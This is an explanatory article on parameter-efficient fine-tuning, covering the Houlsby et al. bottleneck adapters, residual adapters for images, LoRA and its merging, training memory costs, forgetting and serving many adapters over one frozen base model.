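# Adapters and Frozen Base Models in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning

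## What it means to freeze a model and train new parameters

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods adapt a large neural network to a new task by training only a small number of parameters, usually new ones, and leaving the rest unchanged. The original network is the base model, the weights that stay fixed during training are frozen weights, and the small trained addition is an adapter. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) made the idea practical for language models by inserting small trainable layers into a frozen network. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a trained low-rank matrix to a frozen one, later became the leading variant.

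The original motive for freezing the base model was to save storage. Houlsby and colleagues had in mind a cloud service whose customers bring one task after another, where storing a full copy of the network for every task is wasteful. Using one unchanging network with many small attachments also raises the questions of whether the model keeps its old abilities with an attachment in place, whether its safety training still holds, and whether anyone can tell what an attachment does by examining it. Freezing holds less fixed than the word suggests, and the answers depend on exactly what it does hold fixed.

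### Weights, activations and gradients

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations on lists of numbers. A typical layer multiplies its input list (a vector) by a table of numbers (a matrix), then applies a fixed nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative entries with zero. The matrix entries are the network's weights and are the same for every input, while the vectors that the layers compute, called activations, depend on the input. "Features" usually means activations too, viewed as a description of the input that later layers can use.

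During training, a loss function measures how wrong the model's output is on an example. The training program then computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Freezing a weight means skipping this step for it. The gradient calculation must still pass back through frozen layers when there are trainable parameters closer to the input, so the frozen layers affect what the new parameters learn.

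Pretraining is the first long run of training, on a large and general body of data. BERT, the language model that Houlsby and colleagues adapted, was pretrained on large collections of unlabelled text. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues training on a smaller dataset for one task. Pretraining can make the final model much more accurate. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) cites an image network whose accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, rose from 94% to 98% with pretraining, cutting errors by two thirds.

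### Inside a transformer layer

Most of these language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, which is 512 numbers long in the paper's basic version. A stack of layers, each with two main parts, then revises these vectors.

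Attention moves information between positions. For every token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value, each by multiplying the token's vector by a weight matrix. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score for that pair. The layer divides the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, and uses the softmax function to convert them into positive proportions that sum to one. It then outputs the sum of the values weighted by those proportions. In matrix form this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. Vaswani and colleagues run eight such operations in parallel and call each an attention head. "Head" on its own refers to the last layer of a network, which turns its internal features into outputs.

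The feed-forward network handles each position separately. It computes max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, which expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and compresses the result back to 512. These sizes give its two matrices about 2.1 million weights per layer, compared with about 1.0 million in the attention matrices.

Each part has a skip connection, also called a residual connection, which adds the part's output to its input. Layer normalisation then computes the mean and standard deviation of the activations and uses them to rescale the activations, as *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory* (2019) describes, with a few learned numbers to stretch and shift the result. The whole operation is LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)). The original transformer and BERT use this order, though *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) notes that other orders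 exist.

The skip connections allow a helpful picture, due to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They treat the vector at each position as a running sum, the "residual stream", to which every layer contributes. A layer reads by applying a matrix to the current sum and writes by adding its result. Whatever it adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. (The picture sets layer normalisation aside. In BERT the sum passes through a normalisation after each addition, so it fits less exactly there.)

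### Three ways to adapt a base model

Houlsby and colleagues write the base model as φ_w(x), where x is the input and w stands for all the pretrained weights.

One option is to freeze this function and feed its output to a new function χ with its own parameters v. The model then computes χ_v(φ_w(x)), and training changes only v. The simplest case is linear probing, in which χ is a single linear layer, called the head. Kumar and colleagues write the prediction as vᵀg(x), where g(x) is the frozen network's features.

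Full fine-tuning changes the pretrained weights w. It usually also needs a new head, because the new task's labels differ from what the model predicted in pretraining. The head and w are trained together, so each task has its own complete set of weights.

An adapter does something in between. It defines a new function ψ_{w,v}(x) that uses the copied weights w and inserts new parameters v among them, and training changes only v. Houlsby and colleagues choose the starting values v₀ so that ψ_{w,v₀}(x) ≈ φ_w(x), so the adapted network initially behaves almost like the base model. Their adapter layer has an internal skip connection, so it passes its input on almost unchanged while its own weights are near zero. They found that training may fail if the network starts too far from the base model's function. If v has far fewer parameters than w, storing models for many tasks takes little more space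 than storing one.

In practice, the separation between the frozen parameters w and the new parameters v is not quite complete. Houlsby and colleagues also train the head and a new set of layer-normalisation parameters for each task, and *TabLoRA* (2026), in its summary of the field, describes such methods as freezing "most" of the pretrained weights. Recovering the base model requires restoring the original normalisation parameters as well as removing the adapter.

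### Reading features and rewriting them

χ_v(φ_w(x)) is also a function of w and v, so the notation alone does not distinguish a head from an adapter. They differ in where v enters the computation.

A head takes the base model's final features as input. If the base model gives two inputs exactly the same final features, so that φ_w(x₁) = φ_w(x₂), then χ_v returns the same answer for both, whatever v is, and training the head cannot separate them. A milder version of this problem is common, where the final features hold the distinction but in a form that a linear head cannot use.

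Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, measured how much the form of information matters. They trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, on the activations at many depths of image-recognition networks, and blocked the gradient so that the probes could not affect the network. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block of layers. The error fell even though the later layers had no extra information about the picture. By the data processing inequality, a layer computed from the input cannot hold more information about the picture than the input does. The layers rearrange the information until a linear classifier can use it, and pretraining determined which information they rearranged this way.

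An inner adapter can act before the rearranging is finished. It changes the vector that the next frozen layer receives, so that layer computes something different with the same weights. Houlsby and colleagues contrast this with ELMo, an earlier language model whose inner layers supplied features to other systems. They note that ELMo's strategy only reads from the inner layers, whereas adapters "write to the inner layers". In the running-sum picture, the adapter changes what goes into the sum, and every later layer works from the altered total. The adapter still cannot recover a detail that the network dropped entirely earlier on.

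Reading activations with a probe has the advantage of leaving the model unchanged. But a successful probe shows only that information is present in the activations, and later layers may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of networks, urges caution in drawing conclusions from the presence of information alone.

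### Frozen weights, changed behaviour

Freezing a model keeps its original weights fixed, but training an adapter inside it can still change the model's activations and behaviour.

A toy network might have two layers with one weight each. The first layer multiplies its input by 2 and the second multiplies by 5, so an input of 3 becomes 6 and then 30. An adapter between them turns h into h + vh. When v = 0, the adapter has no effect and the output is still 30. If training moves v to −0.5, the adapter turns 6 into 3 and the output becomes 15. Training leaves both original weights, and so the stored base model, unchanged. The first layer still outputs 6, but every activation from the adapter onward has changed.

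When only a new head is trained, the base model's activations stay fixed, and only the final mapping to outputs is new. LoRA also keeps the stored matrix W frozen, but the adapted layer computes with a different matrix. In the notation of *EvoPref* (2026), this matrix is W + BA, where B and A are small trained matrices.

Houlsby and colleagues showed that a model's behaviour can change greatly while its frozen weights stay the same. They trained adapters in a twelve-layer BERT on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Adapters of the size they used reach about 84% accuracy. When the researchers removed all the trained adapters without retraining the model, accuracy dropped to 37%, the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer. The 37% does not measure how well the base model could do this task, because the head and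 the normalisation parameters had trained alongside the adapters and were now receiving activations unlike those they had trained on.

Because freezing leaves w unchanged, removing every trained part restores the base model exactly, as long as someone keeps w. Houlsby and colleagues claim "perfect memory" of previous tasks for their method because each task has its own adapter and the adapters do not interact. The claim is fair for a library of separately stored adapters, but a model with one adapter switched on may not be able to do everything the base model could.

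### Rank and singular vectors

Much of the later evidence concerns the weight difference, which is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights. Describing it requires two ideas from linear algebra. An example is the matrix M with rows (6, 8) and (−4, 3), which acts on vectors with two entries.

Multiplying M by (0.6, 0.8) gives (10, 0), and multiplying it by (−0.8, 0.6) gives (0, 5). The two input vectors have length one and are perpendicular, and the two results are also perpendicular. The singular value decomposition finds such pairs for any matrix. The input directions are the right singular vectors, the output directions, here (1, 0) and (0, 1), are the left singular vectors, and the stretching factors, here 10 and 5, are the singular values. Multiplying a vector by a matrix therefore amounts to taking the vector's component along each input direction, scaling it by the matching singular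 value, and adding up the results along the matching output directions.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, or equivalently the number of independent directions in which it acts. M has rank 2. Deleting its weaker instruction leaves a matrix with rows (6, 8) and (0, 0), which has rank 1. Every output now lies along a single line, and the input's component along (−0.8, 0.6) has no effect. No other rank-1 matrix is closer to M, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries.

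Low rank saves space because a matrix of rank r is the product of a tall thin matrix and a short wide one. A square matrix with 4,096 rows has about 16.8 million entries, but if its rank is 8, it can be stored as two factors with about 66,000 entries in total, or 0.4% as many. LoRA uses this saving by setting an upper limit on the rank of the update BA in advance. The base matrix W and the sum W + BA can both still have full rank. Researchers can also compare a matrix's singular vectors before and after fine-tuning to see whether training strengthened existing directions or introduced new ones.

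### Forgetting and unfamiliar data

Forgetting is the loss of abilities that the base model had before fine-tuning. In older work on networks that learn one task after another, catastrophic forgetting means that retraining on a new task destroys performance on earlier ones. Researchers measure forgetting with a test unrelated to the fine-tuning, which they run on the model before and after. For an adapted model, the result depends on whether the adapter is active during the test. Forgetting is zero with the adapter removed, because the base model's weights were frozen during training.

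A fine-tuned model can also be tested on its new task with data unlike its fine-tuning data. Kumar and colleagues define an in-distribution test as the average loss on new examples from the same distribution as the fine-tuning data, and an out-of-distribution test as the average loss on examples from a different distribution. In their example, a pretrained network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scores 98% on new CIFAR-10 images and 82% on STL, a photograph collection with nearly the same categories. Because these terms are defined relative to the fine-tuning data, out-of-distribution test data can still resemble the pretraining data. This is one reason why leaving the pretrained features unchanged may help.

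### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have studied adapters in several ways, each suited to a different question. Design studies test whether a particular adapter works on given tasks and how many parameters it needs. Theory can show why freezing should help or hurt, but only for networks simple enough to analyse. Controlled comparisons on the same data measure how much adapters and full fine-tuning differ in what they learn and forget. Two models with equal scores may still have reached them through different changes, which researchers can find only by inspecting the weights. Safety experiments test whether fine-tuning through an adapter weakens a model's refusals of harmful requests, or can strengthen them. In an audit test, researchers deliberately train a behaviour into a model and check whether an inspection method finds it, so they can score the method against a known answer. Only observation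 of adapters in use can show what people actually attach to their models, but researchers then have no known answer to check their findings against.

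## The adapter layer of Houlsby et al. (2019) and how it was tested

The main experiment in Houlsby et al. (2019) uses nine tasks and a base model with 330 million parameters. Full fine-tuning creates a separate copy of the model for each task, which adds up to about three billion parameters to store. Training one network on all the tasks together would avoid the copies, but it requires all the data at once, and training it on each task in turn leads to catastrophic forgetting. Houlsby and colleagues wanted to add tasks one at a time without reusing the old data or changing the model's performance on earlier tasks.

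### Residual adapters for images

Rebuffi, Bilen and Vedaldi (2017) had already used a similar method in computer vision. In *Learning multiple visual domains with residual adapters*, they adapted one network to classify ten very different sets of images, including aircraft, flowers, traffic signs and handwritten characters. They placed small modules between the layers of a ResNet trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Each module computes x + α∗x, where x is the activations and α is a set of trained 1×1 filters. A 1×1 filter mixes the features at one point of the image and ignores neighbouring points, so it has a ninth as many weights as one of the network's 3×3 filters. Each new set of images added about 11% to the network's size, so the model for all ten was twice the size of a single network instead of ten times.

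When α is zero, the module passes x on unchanged. Rebuffi and colleagues used this property to counter overfitting on small datasets by raising the weight decay, a penalty that pulls α towards zero. Accuracy on the flower images rose from 66% to 82%. When they matched the decay to each dataset, the adapters averaged 76.9% across the ten datasets, compared with 76.5% for full fine-tuning and 54.3% for a linear classifier on the frozen network.

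These adapters had to be in the network while it was trained on ImageNet, which was a practical drawback. Rebuffi, Bilen and Vedaldi (2018), in *Efficient parametrization of multi-domain deep neural networks*, found that adding them afterwards lowered accuracy by an average of 1.7 points over four datasets. They recommended running the adapter in parallel with a frozen filter, so that both receive the same input and the layer adds their outputs. Houlsby and colleagues also had to add their adapters afterwards, because BERT was already pretrained, but they put them in series, each taking the output of a frozen part as its input. They also tried a parallel version and saw similar performance, so the drawback in vision may not carry over to transformers.

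### One activation's path through the adapter

Let s be the vector for one token as it leaves the attention part of a transformer layer, with d numbers in it. The adapter multiplies s by a matrix W₁ and adds a bias vector b₁, which leaves only m numbers, with m much smaller than d. It applies a nonlinear function σ to each of them. A second matrix W₂ and bias b₂ expand the result to d numbers again, and the internal skip connection adds the original vector:

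A(s) = s + W₂σ(W₁s + b₁) + b₂

The design is called a bottleneck adapter because of its narrow middle, which limits the corrections it can make. The correction depends on s only through m numbers and, apart from the constant b₂, is a linear combination of the m columns of W₂. The nonlinearity adds some flexibility by letting the coefficients vary with the input in ways that a single matrix could not produce.

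Each transformer layer gets two adapters, one after the attention sublayer and one after the feed-forward network. They act before the layer's own skip connection, so each half of the layer now computes LayerNorm(x + A(Sublayer(x))). The sum inside the brackets consists of x, the frozen sublayer's output s, and the adapter's correction, which is computed from s alone. Fichtl, Vladika and Groh (2024), in *Adapter-based Approaches to Knowledge-enhanced Language Models*, describe a popular later version by Pfeiffer and colleagues that keeps only the adapter after the feed-forward network and performs on par with the original.

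Training also updates the layer-normalisation parameters and the head, a linear layer whose input is the final vector of a special token at the start of each text.

Each adapter has 2md + d + m parameters, because W₁ and W₂ have md entries each and the biases have m and d. BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, has d = 768. With m = 64, the two matrices hold 98,304 weights and the biases 832, for a total of 99,136 parameters per adapter. Twelve layers with two adapters each have 2,379,264 adapter parameters. Replacing each bottleneck with a full 768×768 matrix, the equivalent of the vision design, would take about six times as many.

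Having few trainable parameters also speeds up training, though by less than the count might suggest. Rücklé, Geigle and colleagues (2020) timed BERT-base in *AdapterDrop* and found that training steps were up to 60% faster with adapters than with full fine-tuning, because the program can skip the gradients of the frozen weights and stop backpropagation at the first adapter. At inference, the adapted model was 4 to 6% slower than a fully fine-tuned one because every input also passes through the adapter layers.

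### Near-identity initialisation

To keep A(s) close to s at the start of training, Houlsby and colleagues drew the initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.01, cut off at two standard deviations.

A rough calculation shows how small this change is. Suppose the 768 entries of s are each about 1 in size. Each number in the bottleneck is then a sum of 768 products of size about 0.01, which partly cancel and leave about 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28. The nonlinearity removes about half of these numbers, and W₂ multiplies the rest by weights of about 0.01 and sums them. The resulting correction is between 0.01 and 0.02 per entry, or 1 to 2% of the signal. It grows with the square of the initial standard deviation. At 0.1 it would be as large as the signal, and at 1 it would be more than a hundred times the signal, so the frozen layers above would receive mostly noise.

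The experiments are consistent with this estimate. Houlsby and colleagues tried standard deviations from 10⁻⁷ to 1 for the initial weights on two tasks, MNLI and CoLA (which asks whether an English sentence is grammatical). Performance was steady up to 0.01 and fell at larger values, more so on CoLA.

The starting weights cannot all be exactly zero, however, because neither matrix would then change during training. The gradient for W₂ is proportional to the numbers in the bottleneck, which would be zero, and the gradient for W₁ is proportional to W₂, which would also be zero. Small random values avoid this but cause a slight disturbance at the start.

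### Scores against full fine-tuning

Houlsby and colleagues ran their main test on GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks, with the 24-layer BERT-large. They then used BERT-base on 17 more public classification datasets, and tested question answering on SQuAD, where the model must mark the words in a Wikipedia paragraph that answer a question. SQuAD's F1 score measures how much the marked words overlap with the correct ones.

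| Test | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | Parameters trained per task, with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, overall score | 80.4 | 80.0 | 3.6% |
| 17 further datasets, mean accuracy | 73.7% | 73.3% | 1.14% |
| MNLI, validation accuracy | 84.4% | 83.7% | about 2% |
| SQuAD, F1 | 90.7 | 90.4 | 2% |

With adapters, storing the models for all the GLUE tasks takes 1.3 times the parameters of one BERT, compared with 9 times for full fine-tuning. For the 17 datasets, it takes 1.19 times with adapters and 17 times with full fine-tuning.

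The GLUE score for adapters rests on a good deal of selection. For each task the researchers chose among three bottleneck sizes, three learning rates and two training lengths. Because training was unstable, they also repeated it with five random seeds and kept the model that did best on validation data. With the size fixed at 64 the score was 79.6. (The overall scores are not plain averages of the nine task scores in the paper, which come to 82.0 and 81.5, but the gap between the methods is about the same either way.)

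A difference of 0.4 is also small next to the noise on some of these tasks. Google Research's developers write in the notes to the published code, *Adapter-BERT* (2019), that results on small datasets such as MRPC, which tests whether two sentences are paraphrases, may deviate by 2%. The MNLI gap is more certain, at 0.7 points with BERT-base, where the standard errors are 0.1 or less, and 1.8 points on the matching GLUE test with BERT-large. On RTE, the smallest GLUE dataset, adapters were 1.4 points ahead.

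This may be because training only a small number of parameters guards against overfitting when examples are few but limits the model when they are plentiful. The vision results in Rebuffi and colleagues' 2018 paper are consistent with this. Adapters beat full fine-tuning on a small and a medium-sized dataset, but on a collection of more than two million photographs of places, adapters reached 47.2% and full fine-tuning 51.1%. The explanation does not fit every result, however. Adapters lost only 0.1 points on the largest of Houlsby and colleagues' 17 extra datasets, which has about 338,000 training examples.

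The average over those 17 datasets also combines large differences in both directions. Adapters did better than full fine-tuning on eight datasets and worse on nine. They gained 5.2 points on a dataset of political messages and lost 4.2 on a spam-filtering dataset, which accounts for more than half of the average gap. The methods' averages were also close together. An automated search over simpler networks without BERT averaged 72.7%, just one point below full fine-tuning of BERT and 0.6 below adapters. On this evidence adapters are close to full fine-tuning, but no two sensible methods could have differed much on many of these datasets.

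### Position matters more than number

A stronger case for adapters comes from comparing them with fine-tuning only the top layers of the network, the obvious other way to train few parameters. On MNLI, training the top layer alone changed about 9 million parameters and reached 77.8% accuracy. Training adapters of size 64 in all twelve layers changed about 2 million parameters and reached 83.7%.

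Houlsby and colleagues also trained only the layer-normalisation parameters, of which BERT-base has about 40,000. They call the result poor, since performance fell by about 4% on MNLI and 3.5% on CoLA. But the model still scored around 80% on MNLI, higher than when they trained 9 million parameters in the top layer. The vision experiments gave a similar result. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained only the scale and shift parameters in their network's normalisation layers, less than 0.1% of its parameters, average accuracy was 71.8%, compared with 54.3% for the linear classifier on frozen features. Small changes inside a network can evidently do things that a much larger change at its end cannot, as one would expect if some of the information the task needs is no longer in a usable form by the end of the network.

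On the 17 extra datasets, training only the top layers, with the best number of layers chosen for each dataset, gave the highest average of any method (74.0%), but it trained 52.9% of the network per task.

Bottleneck size had little effect on performance. Across the GLUE tasks, mean validation accuracy was 86.2% for size 8, 85.8% for size 64 and 85.7% for size 256. On SQuAD, adapters with a bottleneck of size 2, which amounted to 0.1% of the model's parameters, reached an F1 of 89.9. Houlsby and colleagues also tried several more elaborate designs, with extra layers, added normalisation or other nonlinear functions, but none significantly improved performance.

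These scores are all from 2019. BERT is an encoder, which turns a text into vectors that a head takes as input, and nearly all the tasks were classification. The results established that the method works, but later comparisons have to determine whether adapters still match full fine-tuning in large models that generate text.

### Removing trained adapters

To find out which adapters mattered, Houlsby and colleagues not only removed all of them, which brought the MNLI score down to 37%, but also removed them from shorter runs of consecutive layers, again without retraining. Removing them from any single layer lowered the score by at most 2%. On CoLA, removing all of them left a score of 69%, which again is what a model would get by always giving the most common answer.

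Even if each of the twelve single-layer deletions had reduced accuracy by the full 2%, the losses would sum to only 24%, whereas deleting all the adapters removed 56% of the accuracy on MNLI. Each layer's adapters must therefore be partly replaceable by those in other layers. This is plausible because the skip connections carry each layer's correction to all later layers, which can still work with a sum that lacks one small term.

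Adapters in the lower layers seemed to matter least. On MNLI, deleting the adapters from layers 0 to 4, the five nearest the input, had almost no effect on performance. Houlsby and colleagues suggest that lower layers extract features that many tasks share, and that training automatically concentrates the change in the higher layers.

Alabi, Mosbach and colleagues (2024), in *The Hidden Space of Transformer Language Adapters*, repeated the deletion test on a different kind of model and task. They pretrained a 24-layer text-generating model on English only, then trained adapters to adapt it to German, French, Arabic or Hebrew. They had to train the input and output vocabularies too. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. Deleting one layer's adapter usually made little difference, except in the last two layers, where perplexity rose above 100.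 Deleting three neighbouring adapters in most other places raised perplexity by less than 10 for German and French, but by up to 25 for Arabic and Hebrew, so the languages further from English depended more on each group of adapters.

Alabi and colleagues also converted the activations at every layer into the tokens that the model would predict if it stopped there. Until the last two layers, these tokens were overwhelmingly English. The model apparently does most of its processing in representations it learned in pretraining, and the adapters near the output convert the result into the new language. This is a more concrete explanation of why the late adapters matter than the general idea of task-specific features, although Alabi and colleagues caution that the method only approximates the intermediate predictions.

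Alabi and colleagues tested whether the adapters kept their changes in a part of the activations that the frozen model does not use. They picked out the entries that best distinguished adapted from unadapted activations and set those entries of the adapters' output to zero. Perplexity rose sharply, but it also rose substantially when they zeroed entries at random, so the adaptation was not confined to a separate part of the activations. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to find and cut out a learned behaviour by searching a few activations.

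Deleting a component from a trained network measures how much that network depends on it, but a network trained without the component might have done just as well. Rücklé and colleagues tested this by training adapters for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, with none in the first five layers. The model kept 97.1% of the usual performance averaged over eight GLUE tasks. When they trained adapters in every layer and then deleted those in the first five, performance fell considerably more. The lower adapters therefore contributed to the finished model, but training without them could mostly make up for their absence. CoLA was the most sensitive of the eight tasks, so although deleting the lower adapters was harmless on MNLI, this doesn't hold for every task.

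Placement experiments avoid the problem by training a separate model for each arrangement, but they can have other confounds. In 2018 Rebuffi and colleagues put parallel adapters into only the early, middle or late third of their image network. Average accuracy was 75.3%, 76.4% and 77.4%, against 78.1% with adapters throughout. The late third scored highest of the three, but its adapters also have about sixteen times as many weights as the early ones, because its layers have four times as many feature channels. Houlsby and colleagues' adapters are the same size in every layer, so size cannot explain their result. Later researchers have studied which layers to train by inspecting the trained weights directly.

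The deletions show that the learned change is spread over many layers and that the finished model's performance depends more on the later ones, but not what any one adapter computes.

### How far the "perfect memory" goes

Houlsby and colleagues claim "perfect memory" of earlier tasks, which comes from storing a separate set of trained parameters for each one. To return to an old task, the user loads its parameters into the same frozen network and gets exactly the same function as before.

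Rebuffi and colleagues measured how much ImageNet accuracy a network loses without this separation. Their network classified about 60% of ImageNet pictures correctly before fine-tuning, but only 0.2% to 27% after full fine-tuning on one of the nine other datasets. They also tried training the network to keep giving its old responses while it learned the new task. When the new task was CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred categories, this method left ImageNet accuracy at 21% or 33%, depending on the learning rate. Adapters caused no loss because they leave the original weights frozen.

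Keeping a complete fine-tuned copy of the model for each task also fully preserves performance on earlier tasks. Adapters do the same with a small fraction of the storage, but only as long as the shared weights stay unchanged. Rebuffi and colleagues changed those weights in one experiment by training the whole network on all ten datasets together. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 76.9% to 77.2%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 59.7% to 59.2%.

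Using separate sets also requires choosing the right one for each input. This is easy for a cloud service, because the customer's request identifies the task. When nothing identifies the task, the system has to guess it from the input. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a small extra network to recognise which of ten datasets an image came from, and it was right 99.8% of the time. These datasets are easy to tell apart, since a traffic sign looks nothing like a handwritten letter, but the score on their ten-dataset benchmark still fell from 2,643 to 2,503 points out of a possible 10,000.

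Keeping adapters separate protects old tasks but also stops them from helping new ones. An adapter trained on one kind of sentence pair contributes nothing to the next adapter, which starts again from the base model. According to Fichtl and colleagues, Pfeiffer and colleagues tried to let new tasks benefit somewhat from old ones with AdapterFusion, which trains additional parameters to combine the outputs of several finished adapters. The old adapters stay frozen, so what they learned is preserved, but the combined model has to run all of them. Rücklé and colleagues found that AdapterFusion with eight adapters was 62% slower in use than a fully fine-tuned model.

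## Low-rank adapters and when they can be merged into the model

Adapter layers can slow a model down by much more than the few percent that Rücklé and colleagues measured. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) timed GPT-2 medium, a text-generating model, on a single graphics processor (GPU). Houlsby and colleagues' adapter layers added 8% to the time for a batch of 16 texts of 256 tokens each, but 30% for a single text of 128 tokens. The layers cause this delay despite having few parameters, because a GPU is fast when it does many calculations at once, and it can't start on an adapter layer until the part before it has finished. Hu and colleagues designed LoRA so that a user could add the trained change to the existing weights and run the network without any extra steps.

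### Constructing the update

Let W be a frozen matrix with d rows and k columns. LoRA places two trainable matrices beside it: A, with r rows and k columns, and B, with d rows and r columns. For an input x, the layer computes

h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

The matrix A compresses the k entries of x to r numbers, B expands them to d numbers, and the constant α/r scales the result before the layer adds it to the frozen output. This is the same as using the single matrix W' = W + (α/r)BA, where the update (α/r)BA has rank at most r. Hu and colleagues expected a small r to be enough because earlier research had found that language models can learn a task even when training changes their parameters only within a small random subspace.

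Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. BA is then zero, so the adapted model is exactly the base model at the start, whereas adapter layers slightly disturb it. Training still works with one matrix at zero, but it would not if both matrices were zero. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W', the gradient for B is (α/r)GAᵀ and the gradient for A is (α/r)BᵀG. At the first step, the gradient for A is zero but the gradient for B generally isn't, so B changes first, and A starts to change once B is no longer zero.

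Dividing by r keeps the update from growing with the rank. BA is the sum of r rank-1 matrices, each made from one column of B and the matching row of A, and dividing by r turns the sum into an average. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) shows that the expected first change to the weights is therefore the same at every rank. Hu and colleagues set α to the first r they tried and did not change it afterward. Thinking Machines Lab uses α = 32, which doubles BA when r is 16.

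If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the adapter has rank 16, A and B have 16 × 4,096 = 65,536 entries each. Training therefore changes 131,072 parameters, which is 0.78% of the 16,777,216 in W. For a d × k matrix and an adapter of rank r, the count is r(d + k), so at a fixed rank the percentage falls as the matrix gets larger. For GPT-3's attention matrices, which have 12,288 rows and columns, it would be 0.26% at rank 16.

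The adapters' share of the model's parameters also depends on which matrices receive an adapter. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, often just those for queries and values, while a more recent trend is to adapt every layer. Thinking Machines Lab counts about three million parameters in a rank-1 adapter on all the weight matrices of Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion parameters.

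### What training has to store

Training a weight takes much more memory than using it. Adam, the usual optimiser, sets the size of each step from two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) identifies the cost of keeping these averages as a main motive for LoRA. For each trainable weight, the program has to store:

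- the weight itself
- its gradient
- the average gradient
- the average squared gradient

*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) gives a rule of thumb of 16 gigabytes of memory per billion parameters for full fine-tuning, or 16 bytes per weight. A common breakdown is two bytes each for the weight and its gradient, and four bytes each for a more precise copy of the weight and the two averages. A frozen weight takes only two bytes. At these rates, full fine-tuning of the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs 268 megabytes, while LoRA needs 34 megabytes for the frozen matrix and 2 for the adapter.

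On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the memory for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, which is what 175 billion weights occupy at two bytes each. Nearly all the remaining memory is thus the frozen base model, and storing it in fewer bits reduces the total further. Li and colleagues cite a 65-billion-parameter model that researchers fine-tuned on a single 48-gigabyte GPU, although its weights alone would take 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. (My figures for a single matrix leave out the activations, which the program also has to keep while it computes gradients.)

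LoRA saves less computation than memory. For each weight matrix, full fine-tuning does three calculations that take about the same amount of computation: the layer's output, the gradient that passes back to earlier layers, and the gradient for the weights. A frozen matrix needs only the first two, so Thinking Machines Lab estimates that LoRA uses slightly more than two thirds of the computation of full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues measured a saving close to this when training GPT-3. LoRA processed 43.1 tokens per second on each GPU, compared with 32.5 for full fine-tuning, so the same run took about three quarters of the time.

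### Merging and the nonlinear function

Because Wx + (α/r)BAx equals (W + (α/r)BA)x, a developer can compute W + (α/r)BA once, store it in place of W and discard A and B. The merged matrix is the same size as W, so the merged model runs as fast as the base model.

An adapter layer has a nonlinear function between its two matrices, and in general no single matrix can reproduce it. In the toy network described earlier, with weights 2 and 5, the adapter turned h into h + vh, with v = −0.5 after training. That adapter was linear, so changing the first weight from 2 to 1 would have had the same effect. Suppose instead that the adapter computes h + v·max(0, h). It still turns 6 into 3, but it leaves −6 unchanged. Merging it would require the first weight to be 1 for positive inputs and 2 for negative ones. The adapter layer therefore has to remain a separate module, with its own computation at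 inference.

He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, showed that several methods add a correction Δh to some vector h inside the frozen network, and that the correction passes through a narrow bottleneck. The methods differ in what they train, where they add the correction and which function they apply in the bottleneck. In LoRA this function is the identity, which leaves its input unchanged.

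| Method | What training changes | Can a user merge it into the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter layer | Two small matrices that act on a frozen part's output | No |
| Parallel adapter | The same two matrices, acting on the frozen part's input | No |
| LoRA | Two small matrices beside a frozen matrix | Yes, by addition |
| Prompt tuning | Vectors placed before the input's token vectors | No |
| Prefix tuning | Extra keys and values in every attention layer | No |
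| BitFit | Bias vectors that the base model already has | They are already part of the model |
| (IA)³ | Vectors that scale activations entry by entry | Yes, by multiplication |

He and colleagues used the attention formula to derive a connection between adapters and prefix tuning, the method that looks least like an adapter. Softmax divides a total weight of one between the real tokens and the trained prefixes. If the prefixes receive a share λ, the output is (1 − λ) times the original attention output plus λ times the output of attention to the prefixes alone. Attention to the prefixes alone gives softmax(qP_kᵀ)P_v, where q is the query and P_k and P_v hold the trained keys and values. This is an adapter with softmax as its nonlinear function and the number of prefix vectors as its bottleneck size. The prefixes also reduce the sequence length available for text.

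BitFit adds no parameters, so it is parameter-efficient only in that it trains few of the existing ones. (IA)³ can be merged into the model because scaling the entries of Wx gives the same result as scaling the rows of W. The resulting change to W can have full rank even though training changed only a vector, so training few parameters does not always produce a low-rank change.

### Serving many adapters over one base model

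Merging suits a model that is used for a single task. If a company has a hundred adapters, merging each one produces a hundred full-size models. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues calculated that these would take up 35 terabytes, while one base model and a hundred separate adapters of 35 megabytes each would take up 354 gigabytes.

Separate adapters also let a server process requests for different customers in one batch. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes how the server multiplies the whole batch of inputs by the shared matrix W, then uses each request's own adapter to compute a small correction and adds it to that request's result.

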